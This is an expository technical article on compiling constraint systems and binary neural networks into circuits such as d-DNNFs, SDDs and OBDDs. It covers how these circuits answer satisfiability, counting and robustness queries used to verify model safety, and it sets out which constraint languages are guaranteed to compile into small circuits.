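# Compiling learned models and their safety constraints into circuits for satisfiability and counting queries

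## What is a compiled circuit, and which safety questions can it answer quickly?

Knowledge compilation is a technique from artificial intelligence for converting a set of constraints into a circuit or diagram on which certain questions are easy to answer. The conversion may be slow, but it happens only once, and each of the often many questions that follow takes time proportional to the size of the circuit. Researchers first used the technique for fault diagnosis, planning and hardware verification, and have since applied it to learned models, including neural networks. A circuit equivalent to a model covers all of the model's inputs, including those that nobody thought to test.

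Compilation starts from a constraint system, which is a set of variables, each with finitely many values, and a set of constraints on which values may occur together. A solution assigns each variable a value so that every constraint is satisfied. For example, a car maker's list of options, with rules such as "a tow bar excludes the sports bumper", is a constraint system whose solutions are the cars the factory can build. A satisfiability query determines whether at least one solution exists, and a counting query (also called model counting) computes how many there are. In weighted counting, each value of a variable has a probability, and the query computes the total probability of the solutions.

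Many systems are encoded as a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF), a list of clauses that must all hold, where each clause is an "or" of variables and negated variables. Satisfiability and counting are both hard on CNF. Satisfiability is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which a short certificate lets a computer check a "yes" quickly. Counting is #P-complete, where #P is the class of problems that ask for the number of such certificates. No known algorithm solves either problem in time polynomial in the length of the formula. The obvious method checks all 2ⁿ assignments of n two-valued variables.

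Compilation moves the hard computation to an earlier stage without removing it. Darwiche, in *On the Tractable Counting of Theory Models* (2000), divided the work into an offline phase, which produces the circuit, and an online phase, which may use it for exponentially many queries. Compiling is not worthwhile for a single query. For that reason, *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002), the standard reference on the subject, requires a compiled format to support both a fast satisfiability test and a fast test of whether the system implies a given clause, which can be repeated with different clauses. Compilation is used in practice to analyze configurable products. According to *Pseudo-Boolean d-DNNF Compilation for Expressive Feature Modeling Constructs* (2025), satisfiability, counting and listing the solutions all take linear time on the compiled circuit in that field,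 and none of them has a polynomial-time method on the original clauses.

The circuit may be enormous. Darwiche and Marquis cite a classical result that no method can turn every formula into a polynomial-size data structure with a fast test for implied clauses, unless the polynomial hierarchy (a ladder of complexity classes built on top of NP) collapses, which theorists think very unlikely. A query that takes time linear in the size of the circuit is therefore fast only when the circuit is small. *Compilation and Fast Model Counting beyond CNF* (de Colnet, Szeider and Zhang, 2025) shows that the circuit stays small for systems of certain constraints, including parity constraints, when the system's graph is close to a tree.

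### What makes a query fast

The circuits consist of and-gates and or-gates. A circuit is in negation normal form (NNF) if negation occurs only at its inputs, so that each leaf is true, false or a literal (a variable or its negation). Gates can share sub-circuits, and the size of a circuit is its number of edges. Any circuit of and-gates, or-gates and inverters can be converted to NNF with at most double the size (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020, *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*). Being in NNF does not by itself make queries fast, because a CNF formula is already an NNF circuit.

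An NNF circuit is decomposable, and is called a DNNF, if the inputs of each and-gate share no variables. This property makes it possible to check quickly whether the circuit has a solution by working up from the leaves. Literals and the constant true are satisfiable, but the constant false is not. An or-gate is satisfiable if at least one of its inputs is, and an and-gate is satisfiable if all of its inputs are.

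That rule for and-gates is false for circuits in general. In A ∧ ¬A, each input is satisfiable but the whole is not, since the two inputs need opposite values of A. Decomposability prevents this conflict because the inputs of an and-gate share no variables, so a solution of the left input and a solution of the right input combine into a solution of both. The pass visits each edge once, so checking satisfiability takes time linear in the number of edges.

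Counting solutions requires more than decomposability. At a decomposable and-gate the counts multiply, so three solutions on the left and two on the right give six. At an or-gate, adding the counts is wrong if an assignment satisfies two inputs, because it is counted twice. Darwiche's example is (A ∧ B) ∨ C. Over the three variables, A ∧ B holds for two assignments and C holds for four, which add up to six. The correct count is five, because the assignment with all three variables at 1 satisfies both parts.

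A circuit is deterministic if no assignment satisfies two inputs of the same or-gate, which rules out the overlap. A DNNF with this property is called a d-DNNF. Rewriting the example as (A ∧ B) ∨ (¬A ∧ C) ∨ (A ∧ ¬B ∧ C) makes its parts mutually exclusive, so their counts sum to 2 + 2 + 1 = 5.

The part A ∧ B does not mention C, so its single solution over A and B stands for two solutions over A, B and C. A circuit is smooth if all inputs of each or-gate mention the same variables. To smooth a circuit, we add an always-true factor such as (C ∨ ¬C) wherever a variable is missing, which correctly doubles the count there. Darwiche showed that this step preserves decomposability and determinism and enlarges the circuit by at most a factor proportional to the number of variables, usually far less. In *A Circus of Circuits*, Amarilli, Arenas and colleagues (2024) similarly warn that a simple bottom-up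 sum over a decision diagram misses solutions wherever a path skips a variable.

Counting the solutions of a smooth d-DNNF takes one upward pass. Each literal's leaf gets the value 1, and-gates multiply their inputs, or-gates add theirs, and the top gate gives the count. Setting the leaf ¬A to 0 restricts the count to solutions with A = 1. If the variables are independent, replacing the 1 at each leaf with the probability of its literal gives a probability instead of a count. Darwiche also found that a second, downward pass gives the partial derivative of the count with respect to every leaf. With these derivatives, one can look up in constant time how the count would change if any single literal were added, dropped or flipped.

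A DNNF without determinism makes satisfiability easy to check, but not counting. Any "or" of "and" terms (a formula in disjunctive normal form) is a DNNF, and counting the solutions of such formulas is #P-complete. Even checking whether a DNNF is true for every assignment has no polynomial-time method unless P = NP. *#CFG and #DNNF admit FPRAS* (Meel and de Colnet, 2024) gave the first polynomial-time randomized algorithm that estimates the count within any chosen relative error, with any chosen confidence. The running-time bound for its central routine grows with the fifteenth power of the number of variables and the fourteenth power of the circuit's size (after a conversion that can square that size), so for now the result matters more to theory than to practice.

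Determinism is harder to check than decomposability. The wiring shows whether an and-gate is decomposable, but whether two inputs of an or-gate overlap depends on what they compute. Capelli, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *A canonical generalization of OBDD* that deciding this for a given or-gate in a DNNF is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard as proving that a formula has no solution. Compilers avoid the problem by building or-gates whose inputs are mutually exclusive. They pick a variable x, compile the system once with x = 1 and once with x = 0, and join the results as (x ∧ α) ∨ (¬x ∧ β). The two sides require different values of x, so they cannot overlap. Huang and Darwiche (2007) showed in *The Language of Search* that the recorded trace of an exhaustive search of this kind is a compiled circuit. *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* (2026) reports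 that current d-DNNF compilers such as C2D, Dsharp, d4 and SharpSAT-TD typically produce circuits whose or-gates all have the form (x ∧ α) ∨ (¬x ∧ β).

### A neuron with three inputs

A small example from Shi and colleagues shows all of this at work on a piece of a neural network. They study binary neural networks, in which the inputs and the outputs of all neurons are 0 or 1. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, and fires (outputs 1) if the sum is at least 0. Take the neuron that fires when A + B − C − 1 ≥ 0. If C is 0, at least one of A and B must be 1. If C is 1, both must be. As a formula:

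[¬C ∧ (A ∨ B)] ∨ [C ∧ A ∧ B]

The formula does not record the exact weights. A neuron that fires when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52 accepts the same inputs as the neuron above, so it has the same circuit.

Drawn as a circuit, the formula has an or-gate at the top with two and-gates below it. The left and-gate joins ¬C to a small or-gate over A and B, and the right and-gate joins C, A and B. The inputs to each and-gate share no variables, so this is a DNNF, and one upward pass confirms that the neuron can fire. The top or-gate is deterministic because one input requires C to be false and the other requires it to be true. The small or-gate is not deterministic, since A = B = 1 satisfies both of its inputs. After smoothing, counting on this circuit gives 2 + 2 = 4 for A ∨ B and 5 for the whole neuron. Both counts are one too high because the small or-gate counts A = B = 1 twice.

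Replacing A ∨ B with A ∨ (¬A ∧ B) corrects the count. Smoothing turns the left input into A ∧ (B ∨ ¬B), which has a count of 2, and ¬A ∧ B has a count of 1, so the small or-gate has a count of 3. Multiplying by the 1 at ¬C leaves 3. The right and-gate adds 1 at the top or-gate, for a total of 4, so the neuron accepts 4 of its 8 possible inputs. If A and B are fair coins and C is 1 with probability 0.1, the same pass with probabilities at the leaves gives the probability that the neuron accepts, 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7.

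The neuron also has a decision diagram, which tests C first and then A. If C = 0, the diagram accepts when A = 1 and tests B when A = 0. If C = 1, it rejects when A = 0 and tests B when A = 1. Both branches share the same B node, which accepts if B = 1 and rejects otherwise, so the diagram needs four test nodes in total.

### The main types of circuit

A diagram like this one, which tests variables in the same order on every path and ends in 0 or 1, is an ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD). It is a d-DNNF in compact notation, because a node that tests v stands for (v ∧ α) ∨ (¬v ∧ β), where α and β are the formulas for its two children. The variable order can greatly affect an OBDD's size. Darwiche and Marquis give the example of a formula that is true exactly when two n-bit strings x and y are equal. Its OBDD is small if the order interleaves the strings (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on) and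 exponentially large if all of x comes before all of y.

A sentential decision diagram (SDD) replaces the OBDD's linear variable order with a binary tree, called a vtree, that has one variable at each leaf. At each branching of the tree, the function splits into cases, written (p₁ ∧ s₁) ∨ (p₂ ∧ s₂) ∨ …. The conditions pᵢ use only variables from the left branch, and exactly one of them holds for any assignment to those variables. The consequences sᵢ use only variables from the right branch. An OBDD is the special case in which the conditions are always x and ¬x for a single variable x.

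From most to least succinct, the order is DNNF, d-DNNF, SDD, OBDD. One format is more succinct than another if it never needs more than polynomially larger circuits and sometimes needs far smaller ones. Darwiche and Marquis proved the gap between DNNF and d-DNNF, assuming the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse. Bova proved an exponential gap between SDD and OBDD in *SDDs are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs* (2016). Structured d-DNNFs, whose and-gates all split their variables according to one vtree, lie between SDD and general d-DNNF. Vinall-Smeeth (2024) proved in *Structured d-DNNF Is Not Closed Under Negation* that they can be superpolynomially smaller than any equivalent SDD.

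Smaller circuits support fewer operations. In the table below, "no" means that no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP.

| Task | DNNF | d-DNNF | SDD | OBDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a solution? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Do all assignments satisfy it? | no | yes | yes | yes |
| How many solutions? | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Are two circuits equivalent? | no | unknown in 2002 | yes, same vtree | yes |
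| Fix some variables | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Negate | no | unknown in 2002 | yes | yes |
| Conjoin two circuits | no | no | yes, same vtree | yes, same order |

Darwiche and Marquis advise listing the operations that an application needs and then choosing the most succinct format that supports them. In their tables, a stricter format sometimes lacks an operation that a looser one supports. For example, any set of variables can be eliminated from a DNNF in polynomial time, keeping what the system implies about the rest, but an OBDD does not allow this in polynomial time.

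SDDs have a canonical form, unique for each function and vtree, which makes them convenient to compare and simplify. But Capelli and colleagues point out that the canonical form of a conjunction can be exponentially larger than the canonical forms of its two parts, which qualifies the "yes" for conjoining SDDs. They propose a new format, tree decision diagrams, that keeps the vtree but lets two canonical diagrams be combined efficiently into a third. Its canonical form is also the smallest, and the format is still more succinct than OBDDs.

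### Safety questions as queries

When a circuit represents a model, the circuit's solutions are the inputs the model accepts. If the circuit also has variables for the outputs, its solutions are the input-output pairs that can occur. Many questions about safe behaviour then become queries on the circuit.

| Safety question | Query | On an uncompiled model | On a compiled one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a forbidden output occur? | satisfiability of model and violation | NP-complete | linear on a DNNF of the two together |
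| How often does it occur? | counting, weighted if inputs differ in probability | #P-complete | linear on a smooth d-DNNF of the two together |
| How many input bits must flip to change this decision? | shortest path | coNP-complete | linear on an OBDD |
| How many must flip on average? | repeated conjunction and counting | PP-hard | no general guarantee |

Formal verification usually checks whether a forbidden output can occur, and a "no" holds for every input in the model's domain. How often the output occurs matters when some failures are unavoidable and their rate decides whether the model is acceptable. This rate is computed over a chosen distribution of inputs, so it is only as realistic as that distribution.

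Shi and colleagues define the robustness of a decision as the smallest number of input bits that one must flip to reverse it. Determining whether this number is at least k is coNP-complete. For problems in coNP, a computer can check a "no" answer quickly if given a short certificate, which here is a nearby input with the opposite label. The problem is hard because a formula that is true everywhere has no opposite label to reach, so anyone who could always compute robustness could also recognise such formulas. Shi and colleagues argue from formulas, but the result carries over to networks because a neuron with a step activation can compute an "and" or an "or".

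On an OBDD the same number is the length of a shortest path. Say the model accepts the input in question. Starting at the top, each test node offers two ways on. Following the input's actual value costs nothing and following the opposite value costs one flip. If y is the input's value for the variable under test and x the values of the rest, Shi and colleagues write

r(f; y, x) = min { r(f with y; x), 1 + r(f with y flipped; x) },

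where r is 0 once the remaining function is constantly false and infinite once it is constantly true. For an input that the model rejects, false and true change places. Each node needs only one evaluation, so the cost is linear.

For the three-input neuron, take the accepted input A = 1, B = 1, C = 0. At the node that tests B, one flip leads to rejection. At the node that tests A under C = 0, rejection takes two flips, because A = 1 leads straight to acceptance and both A and B must change to 0. At the node that tests A under C = 1, one flip is enough, but reaching that node already requires flipping C. Both routes therefore take two flips in total, so the decision survives any single error in its input bits.

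The method extends to circuits that are not OBDDs if one has a DNNF for the opposite label. One assigns 1 to each literal that contradicts the input and 0 to the others, then adds values at and-gates and takes the minimum at or-gates. This is a variant of finding the solution with the fewest variables set to false, which Darwiche lists as a linear operation on a DNNF. Needing a DNNF for the opposite label is a real restriction, because no efficient way is known to turn a d-DNNF for acceptance into one for rejection.

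Average robustness is harder to compute. Shi and colleagues proved that deciding whether a model's average robustness over its accepted inputs reaches a given value is PP-hard. PP contains the problems of deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a condition, and it includes all of NP. Their proof joins a new variable to a formula with an "and", so flipping that variable alone turns any accepted input into a rejected one. The total robustness therefore equals the number of solutions.

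Their algorithm builds a sequence of functions, starting with h₁, the model's function f. Each later function accepts the inputs that the previous one accepts both before and after any single bit flip. Formally, hₖ is the conjunction, over all variables X, of hₖ₋₁ with X set to 1 and hₖ₋₁ with X set to 0. The solutions of hₖ are the accepted inputs that stay accepted after any k − 1 flips, so counting the solutions of each hₖ gives the distribution of robustness. For the neuron, h₁ has four solutions, h₂ has only A = B = 1, C = 0, and h₃ has none. Three accepted inputs therefore have robustness 1 and one has robustness 2. The rejected inputs happen to show the same pattern, so the average over all eight inputs is 10/8 = 1.25 flips.

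Each layer requires a long series of conjunctions, and each conjunction may enlarge the circuit. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the sequence can take exponential time even on SDDs, but they completed it for small networks that distinguish handwritten digits in images of 256 black-and-white pixels.

### Joining the model and the property

The first two rows of the table omit a step. Checking a property means looking for an input on which the model runs and the property fails, so the circuit must represent the conjunction of the model and the violation, not just the model. Whether this conjunction can be computed quickly depends on the violation and the type of circuit.

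Checking a safety property is fast if a violation only fixes the values of some variables. Suppose the property is "the neuron never fires when C is 1 and A is 0". A violation would be the neuron firing with C = 1 and A = 0, so we write these values into the leaves of the compiled neuron and run the satisfiability pass. The left and-gate fails because ¬C is false, and the right one fails because A is false, so the neuron cannot fire and the property holds. Darwiche showed that fixing variables in a DNNF takes linear time and leaves it a DNNF. Darwiche and Marquis confirm that it also preserves determinism, so counting still works.

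Conjoining a model with a violation is fast if both are OBDDs with the same variable order. The algorithm goes through the two diagrams in step and creates a node for each pair of positions that can occur together, so diagrams with s and t nodes give at most about s × t pairs. Conjoining two SDDs on the same vtree is equally fast. Negation is also fast in both formats (in an OBDD, it swaps the 0 and the 1 at the ends), which helps when the property is written down but the check needs its violation. However, the bound applies to a single conjunction, and when many properties are conjoined one after another, each step can multiply the size.

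Many useful conditions fit this pattern. One is the Hamming ball, the set of inputs that differ from a given input in at most r positions. Its OBDD only has to count differences up to r, so it needs roughly (r + 1) × n nodes for n variables, in whatever order the model's diagram uses. If the model accepts the given input, conjoining the ball with the model's rejected inputs and counting the results gives the number of nearby inputs on which the decision changes. Around A = B = 1, C = 0, the decision changes on none of the inputs for r = 1 and on 3 of the 7 for r = 2.

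No polynomial-time method can conjoin two arbitrary d-DNNFs unless P = NP. Darwiche and Marquis cite the known result that deciding whether two OBDDs with different variable orders have a common solution is NP-complete. Every OBDD is a d-DNNF, so if d-DNNFs could be conjoined in polynomial time, one could solve this problem by conjoining the two diagrams and checking the result for satisfiability in linear time. Even when the model and the violation each compile into a small d-DNNF, checking whether they have a common solution can therefore still be hard. Structured d-DNNFs on a common vtree can be conjoined in polynomial time, but by Vinall-Smeeth's theorem, negating a property in that format can make its circuit much larger.

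In practice, the violation often involves only k of the model's variables. One can then go through the 2ᵏ settings of those variables, fix each setting in both circuits, and join the results with an or-gate. The parts are mutually exclusive, so the result is again a d-DNNF, larger by a factor of at most about 2ᵏ. This is feasible for a rule about five variables but not for one about fifty. For larger rules, one can instead add the violation to the constraint system before compiling, but each property then requires a new compilation.

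## Which kinds of constraint are guaranteed to compile into a small circuit?

Some formulas have no small circuit. The classical proof of this assumes that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, and Darwiche and Marquis left an unconditional proof as an open problem. *A Strongly Exponential Separation of DNNFs from CNF Formulas* (Bova, Capelli and colleagues, 2014) gives such a proof.

Restricting a formula to clauses of the form x ∨ y does not guarantee a small DNNF. Some formulas of this form are built from expanders, which are graphs that have few edges but in which every set of up to half the vertices has many neighbours outside the set. Each vertex is a variable, and each edge contributes a clause on its two ends. For n variables, every DNNF of such a formula has size 2^Ω(n), which means at least 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0 once n is large enough.

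These simple constraints have no small circuit, even though setting every variable to 1 satisfies all the clauses and makes the satisfiability query trivial. *A characterization of efficiently compilable constraint languages* (Berkholz, Mengel and Wilhelm, 2024) determines exactly which constraint languages guarantee a small circuit. A constraint language is a fixed finite set of relations from which one draws the constraints of a system. The system may have any number of variables and may arrange its constraints in any way. The guarantee holds for a language if every system over it has a circuit of polynomial size.

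### The selection matrix

The criterion applies to a constraint's variables two at a time. For a constraint R and two of its variables, x and y, the selection matrix has a row for each value of x and a column for each value of y. The entry in row p and column q is the set of all assignments to the other variables that satisfy R together with x = p and y = q.

Berkholz and colleagues give an example with three values a, b and c and four variables x, y, z and v. The constraint has five solutions, written in that order: aaaa, bbab, bbac, bbcc and cbca. The entries of its matrix for x and y are values of z and v:

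| | y = a | y = b | y = c |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = a | aa | empty | empty |
| x = b | empty | ab, ac, cc | empty |
| x = c | empty | ca | empty |

A selection matrix is a proper block matrix if its non-empty entries form rectangular blocks and no two blocks share a row or a column. The matrix above has two blocks, one in row a and column a, the other in rows b and c and column b. Equivalently, a matrix is a proper block matrix if no two rows and two columns cross at exactly three non-empty entries out of four. In a proper block matrix, the value of x determines the block, and within the block any value of x goes with any value of y.

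The other variables matter because they can link x and y even within a block. A set of solutions is decomposable for a split of the variables into two groups if combining any solution's values on the first group with any solution's values on the second always gives a solution in the set. R is blockwise decomposable in x and y if its selection matrix is a proper block matrix and the solutions in each block are decomposable for some split that separates x from y. It is uniformly blockwise decomposable in x and y if the same split works for all blocks. R is (uniformly) blockwise decomposable if this holds for every pair of its variables.

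In the example, y has only one value in each block, so the split into {y} and {x, z, v} works for both blocks, and the constraint passes for x and y. It fails for x and z, which take only the value pairs aa, ba, bc and cc. The rows x = a and x = b meet the columns z = a and z = c in three non-empty entries and one empty one, since x = a never occurs with z = c.

A language can fail even if each of its relations passes. Suppose the values are the two-bit strings 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the language has two relations, "the first bits agree" and "the second bits agree". Each relation has a matrix of two full blocks and passes. If x and z must agree in the first bit, and z and y in the second, then each pair of x and y allows exactly one z, which takes its first bit from x and its second from y. The matrix for x and y has 16 non-empty entries that form a single block, but z depends on both x and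 y, so it can't go on either side of a split.

The criterion covers every relation that one can define from the language by joining constraints, equating variables and then hiding some variables. A language is strongly (uniformly) blockwise decomposable if all of these relations are (uniformly) blockwise decomposable. The definition allows hidden variables because eliminating a variable from a DNNF never enlarges it, so if a definable relation requires large circuits, the systems that define it do too.

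### The two theorems

One dichotomy covers formats that fix how the variables are arranged, and the other covers formats that do not. An ordered decision diagram is an OBDD whose variables may have more than two values. A free decision diagram also tests each variable at most once on a path, but different paths may test the variables in different orders.

- If a language is strongly uniformly blockwise decomposable, a polynomial-time algorithm converts every system over it into an ordered decision diagram. If it is not, some systems over it have no structured DNNF smaller than 2^Ω(n), where n is the size of the system.
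- If a language is strongly blockwise decomposable, a polynomial-time algorithm converts every system over it into a free decision diagram. If it is not, some systems over it have no DNNF of any kind smaller than 2^Ω(n).

A DNNF can be exponentially smaller than any equivalent free diagram, but if all systems over a constraint language have polynomial-size DNNFs, they also all have polynomial-size free diagrams. Allowing DNNFs instead of free diagrams therefore does not add to the languages that are guaranteed to compile to polynomial size. The same holds for structured DNNFs and ordered diagrams. SDDs lie between these two formats, so the theorem on ordered diagrams also determines which languages have polynomial-size SDDs. When a language does guarantee polynomial-size diagrams, they support counting as well as satisfiability, because decision diagrams are deterministic.

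Berkholz and colleagues prove both lower bounds on circuit size unconditionally, so the bounds would hold even if P were equal to NP. Complexity theory has similar dichotomies for the queries, but the hardness half of each depends on an assumption such as P ≠ NP. Schaefer proved the first in 1978, for deciding whether a system of Boolean constraints has a solution, and later work extended the classification to all finite sets of values and to counting.

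For languages that pass, an ordered diagram for n variables with d values each needs at most about n^(1 + log₂ d) nodes, which is n² for two values and n³ for four. The algorithm works because a system over such a language is equivalent to a set of two-variable constraints whose graph is a tree. Every tree has a vertex whose removal leaves pieces with at most half of the vertices each. The diagram tests that variable first. For each of its d values, the pieces are independent, so the diagram can handle them one after another, and the algorithm repeats the process on each piece. The pieces shrink to single variables after about log₂ n rounds, and each round multiplies the size by at most d.

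Free diagrams need only linear size. If a group of variables does not split into independent parts, the matrix for any two of its variables x and y has at least two blocks, because a single block would give a split. Fixing x therefore confines y to one block and rules out at least one of y's possible values. After at most d nested tests, every variable has only one value left, so the branching multiplies the size by a factor that depends on d but not on n.

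Both algorithms count solutions to determine which entries of a selection matrix are empty. A known algorithm counts solutions in polynomial time for every strongly blockwise decomposable language, so a single count can be done efficiently without compiling. A compiled diagram is useful for repeated or more varied queries.

### Why all other languages fail

The lower bounds come from communication complexity, which studies how much information two parties must exchange when each knows only part of an input. If we split the variables into a left and a right group, a rectangle is the set of all combinations of certain assignments to the left group with certain assignments to the right group. The rectangle is balanced if neither group is much larger than the other.

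The solutions of a DNNF with s gates can be covered by at most s balanced rectangles. The circuit accepts each solution through a trace, which follows all inputs of each and-gate and one satisfied input of each or-gate. By decomposability, the trace is a tree in which no variable occurs twice. Walking down from the top, one reaches a gate g with roughly between a third and two thirds of the variables below it. All solutions with a trace through g form a rectangle, because the part of a trace below g shares no variables with the rest, so parts from two traces can be combined into a new one. One then removes g and repeats the process with a solution that the remaining circuit still accepts, until there are none. Each round removes one gate and produces one rectangle, so there are at most s rectangles. A system whose solutions need exponentially many balanced rectangles therefore has no small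 DNNF.

Expander graphs provide such systems, with a clause x ∨ y for each edge joining variables x and y. However the variables are divided into two balanced groups, a number of edges proportional to n run between the groups and are far enough apart that a change at one does not disturb the others. If a rectangle allows a value for x and a value for y at the ends of one of these edges, it must also allow the two values together. The clause forbids x and y from both being 0, so at least one of them must be 1 throughout the rectangle.

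A rectangle thus keeps one endpoint of every crossing edge at 1 in all its solutions. If that endpoint is x, changing any of these solutions by setting x to 0 and x's neighbours to 1 gives a solution outside the rectangle. Only a bounded number of solutions can lead to the same new one, because each variable has a bounded number of neighbours. Making such changes at any subset of k crossing edges shows that the system has at least (1 + δ)^k times as many solutions as the rectangle, for some constant δ > 0. Covering all the solutions therefore takes at least (1 + δ)^k rectangles, and k grows in proportion to n.

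The same argument works for any relation whose matrix has two rows and two columns that meet in four entries, exactly one of which is empty. With small changes, it also works if the matrix is a proper block matrix but one of its blocks does not split. Here too, a rectangle must leave out some of the relation's solutions at each crossing edge.

The theorem's exponential lower bound is too weak to be useful for a system with a few thousand variables. In the graphs that Berkholz and colleagues use, a variable can have up to 18 neighbours, which makes δ at most 2⁻¹⁹. The guaranteed number of rectangles therefore doubles at most once per 360,000 or so crossing edges. Actual circuits may be far larger than this bound.

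For structured DNNFs, all rectangles share one split, which comes from the vtree. This allows a simpler argument, using a fooling set from communication complexity. Suppose a constraint has two solutions α and β such that, for every split that separates x from y, exchanging halves between α and β gives at least one assignment that violates the constraint. Suppose also that there are n separate copies of the constraint and that the split separates x from y in every copy. Choosing α or β for each copy gives 2ⁿ solutions. If a rectangle contained two of them, they would differ in some copy, and the rectangle would also contain the two assignments made by exchanging their halves, at least one of which violates the constraint in that copy. Each of the 2ⁿ solutions therefore needs its own rectangle. A graph with many well-spaced edges across every balanced split ensures that the split separates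 x from y in enough copies.

### Variables with two values

For Boolean variables, a language meets the criterion exactly when each of its relations is a conjunction of equalities (x = y), disequalities (x ≠ y) and fixed values (x = 0 or x = 1). If it contains any other relation, some systems over it need DNNFs of exponential size. Free diagrams have no advantage over ordered ones here, so the two theorems give the same criterion.

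The restriction is so severe because a Boolean selection matrix has only two rows and two columns. If a group of at least two variables does not split into independent parts, then, as above, the matrix for any two of them, x and y, has at least two blocks. In a 2×2 matrix, the non-empty entries must then lie on one of the two diagonals, so either x = y in every solution or x ≠ y in every solution. The value of one variable therefore determines all the others, and the group has exactly two solutions, each the complement of the other.

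Berkholz and colleagues illustrate the case that passes with a system on six variables:

a = b, c = d, b ≠ c, b ≠ d, e ≠ f, b = 1, d = 0

One can draw the variables as vertices and the equalities and disequalities as edges. The graph has two connected parts, {a, b, c, d} and {e, f}. In the first part, b = 1 forces a = 1 and d = 0 forces c = 0, and both disequalities hold. In the second part, e is free and f is its opposite. The system therefore has two solutions, 110001 and 110010 in alphabetical order. An ordered diagram needs one test node for each of a, b, c, d and e and two for f, so seven in total. The selection matrix for a and e shows the block structure (entries are values of b, c, d and f):

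| | e = 0 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | empty | empty |
| a = 1 | 1001 | 1000 |

The non-empty entries form one block, and its solutions are decomposable for the split into {a, b, c, d} and {e, f}. Any system of this type is just as easy. If the constraints don't contradict one another, each connected part doubles the number of solutions, unless it contains a fixed value, in which case the number stays the same. Without b = 1 and d = 0, the system above would have four solutions.

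The clause x ∨ y fails at once. Its only variables are x and y, so an entry of its matrix shows just whether the clause allows the pair:

| | y = 0 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | empty | allowed |
| x = 1 | allowed | allowed |

This is the forbidden pattern of three non-empty entries and one empty one. Of the 16 relations on two Boolean variables, only the four clauses with two literals fail: x ∨ y, x ∨ ¬y, ¬x ∨ y and ¬x ∨ ¬y. They include every "if x then y" and every "not both", so the car maker's rule that a tow bar excludes the sports bumper is outside the guarantee, although compilers handle many product configurations well. The same test applies to the rules that encode logic gates and neurons.

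### A language that needs free diagrams

With more than two values, there are languages that compile into free diagrams but not into ordered ones. Berkholz and colleagues found one with four values a, b, c and d and a single relation on variables x, y, u and v. The relation allows two kinds of solution:

- All four variables have values in {a, b}, with u = x and v = y.
- All four variables have values in {c, d}, with v = x and u = y.

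The matrix for x and y has two blocks, one for each kind. The solutions in the {a, b} block decompose under the split into {x, u} and {y, v}, and those in the {c, d} block decompose under the split into {x, v} and {y, u}. No single split works for both blocks, so the relation is blockwise decomposable in x and y but not uniformly blockwise decomposable.

A free diagram can test x first and order the remaining variables differently depending on its value. It tests u next if x is a or b, and v next if x is c or d. An ordered diagram must use the same order in both cases. This adds little to the diagram's size for a single constraint, but for some systems of constraints over the language, every ordered diagram, and even every structured DNNF, has exponential size.

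For safety checks, the difference affects how one can use the compiled circuit. Free diagrams are not in general easy to conjoin with a separately compiled property, whereas ordered diagrams are if they share a variable order. A system over the four-value language always has a small diagram that makes its own solutions easy to count. However, one may have to add a complicated property before compiling, and its constraints may fall outside the language.

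### Parity constraints, which are easy to count but not to compile

A system without a small circuit may still be easy to query. The clearest example is the parity constraint, which requires that the number of ones among certain variables be odd, or that it be even. For three variables whose sum must be odd, the selection matrix for x and y contains these values of z:

| | y = 0 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
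| x = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x = 1 | 0 | 1 |

No entry is empty, so the matrix is a proper block matrix with a single block. That block does not split, because z depends on both x and y. By the Boolean theorem, some systems of parity constraints therefore need DNNFs of exponential size.

Satisfiability and counting queries are nevertheless easy to answer for parity constraints. A parity constraint is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, and Gaussian elimination solves systems of such equations in polynomial time. A solvable system with n variables and r independent equations has exactly 2^(n − r) solutions.

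de Colnet and Mengel (2021), in *Characterizing Tseitin-formulas with short regular resolution refutations*, studied parity systems that come from graphs, known as Tseitin formulas. Each edge is a variable, and each vertex v has a constraint that the edges at v must sum to a given bit c(v) modulo 2. Adding up the constraints of a connected graph counts each edge twice, which gives 0 on the left and the sum of all the bits on the right. The system can therefore have a solution only if that sum is even, and in that case a solution always exists. One equation follows from the others, so a connected graph with E edges and V vertices has 2^(E − V + 1) solutions.

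Four vertices that are all joined to one another have six edges. If every bit is 0, there are 2³ = 8 solutions. They are the empty set of edges, the four triangles and the three cycles through all four vertices. A connected graph with 100 vertices and three edges at each vertex has 150 edges, and if the bits have an even sum, the formula gives 2⁵¹ solutions.

The circuits for these systems can still be huge. Suppose a rectangle contains only solutions, and some vertex has edges in both the left and the right group of variables. All left halves in the rectangle must have the same parity at that vertex, because if two differed, pairing both with the same right half would violate the vertex's constraint at least once. The constraint therefore splits into one on the left edges and one on the right edges, which halves the number of solutions the rectangle can contain. If there are k such vertices,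 and the graph stays connected after each is split in two, the rectangle contains at most a 2⁻ᵏ share of all solutions, so covering them all takes at least 2ᵏ rectangles.

To turn this into a bound on DNNF size, de Colnet and Mengel describe a game in which one player covers the solutions with rectangles and an opponent chooses the splits. They show that the opponent can always force many split vertices if the graph has large treewidth, a measure of how far it is from being a tree. If the number of edges at each vertex is bounded, every DNNF of a solvable system has size at least 2^Ω(t), where t is the graph's treewidth.

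*Lower Bounds on Intermediate Results in Bottom-Up Knowledge Compilation* (2021) points out that a single parity constraint has a structured DNNF of linear size for every vtree, because a circuit only needs to track whether the sum so far is odd or even. The paper also examines systems of parity constraints that have no solution. The final circuit for such a system is just the constant false, but a compiler that conjoins the constraints one by one may have to build very large circuits along the way. This matters for safety checks, where the hoped-for result is a system with no solution, meaning that no violation exists.

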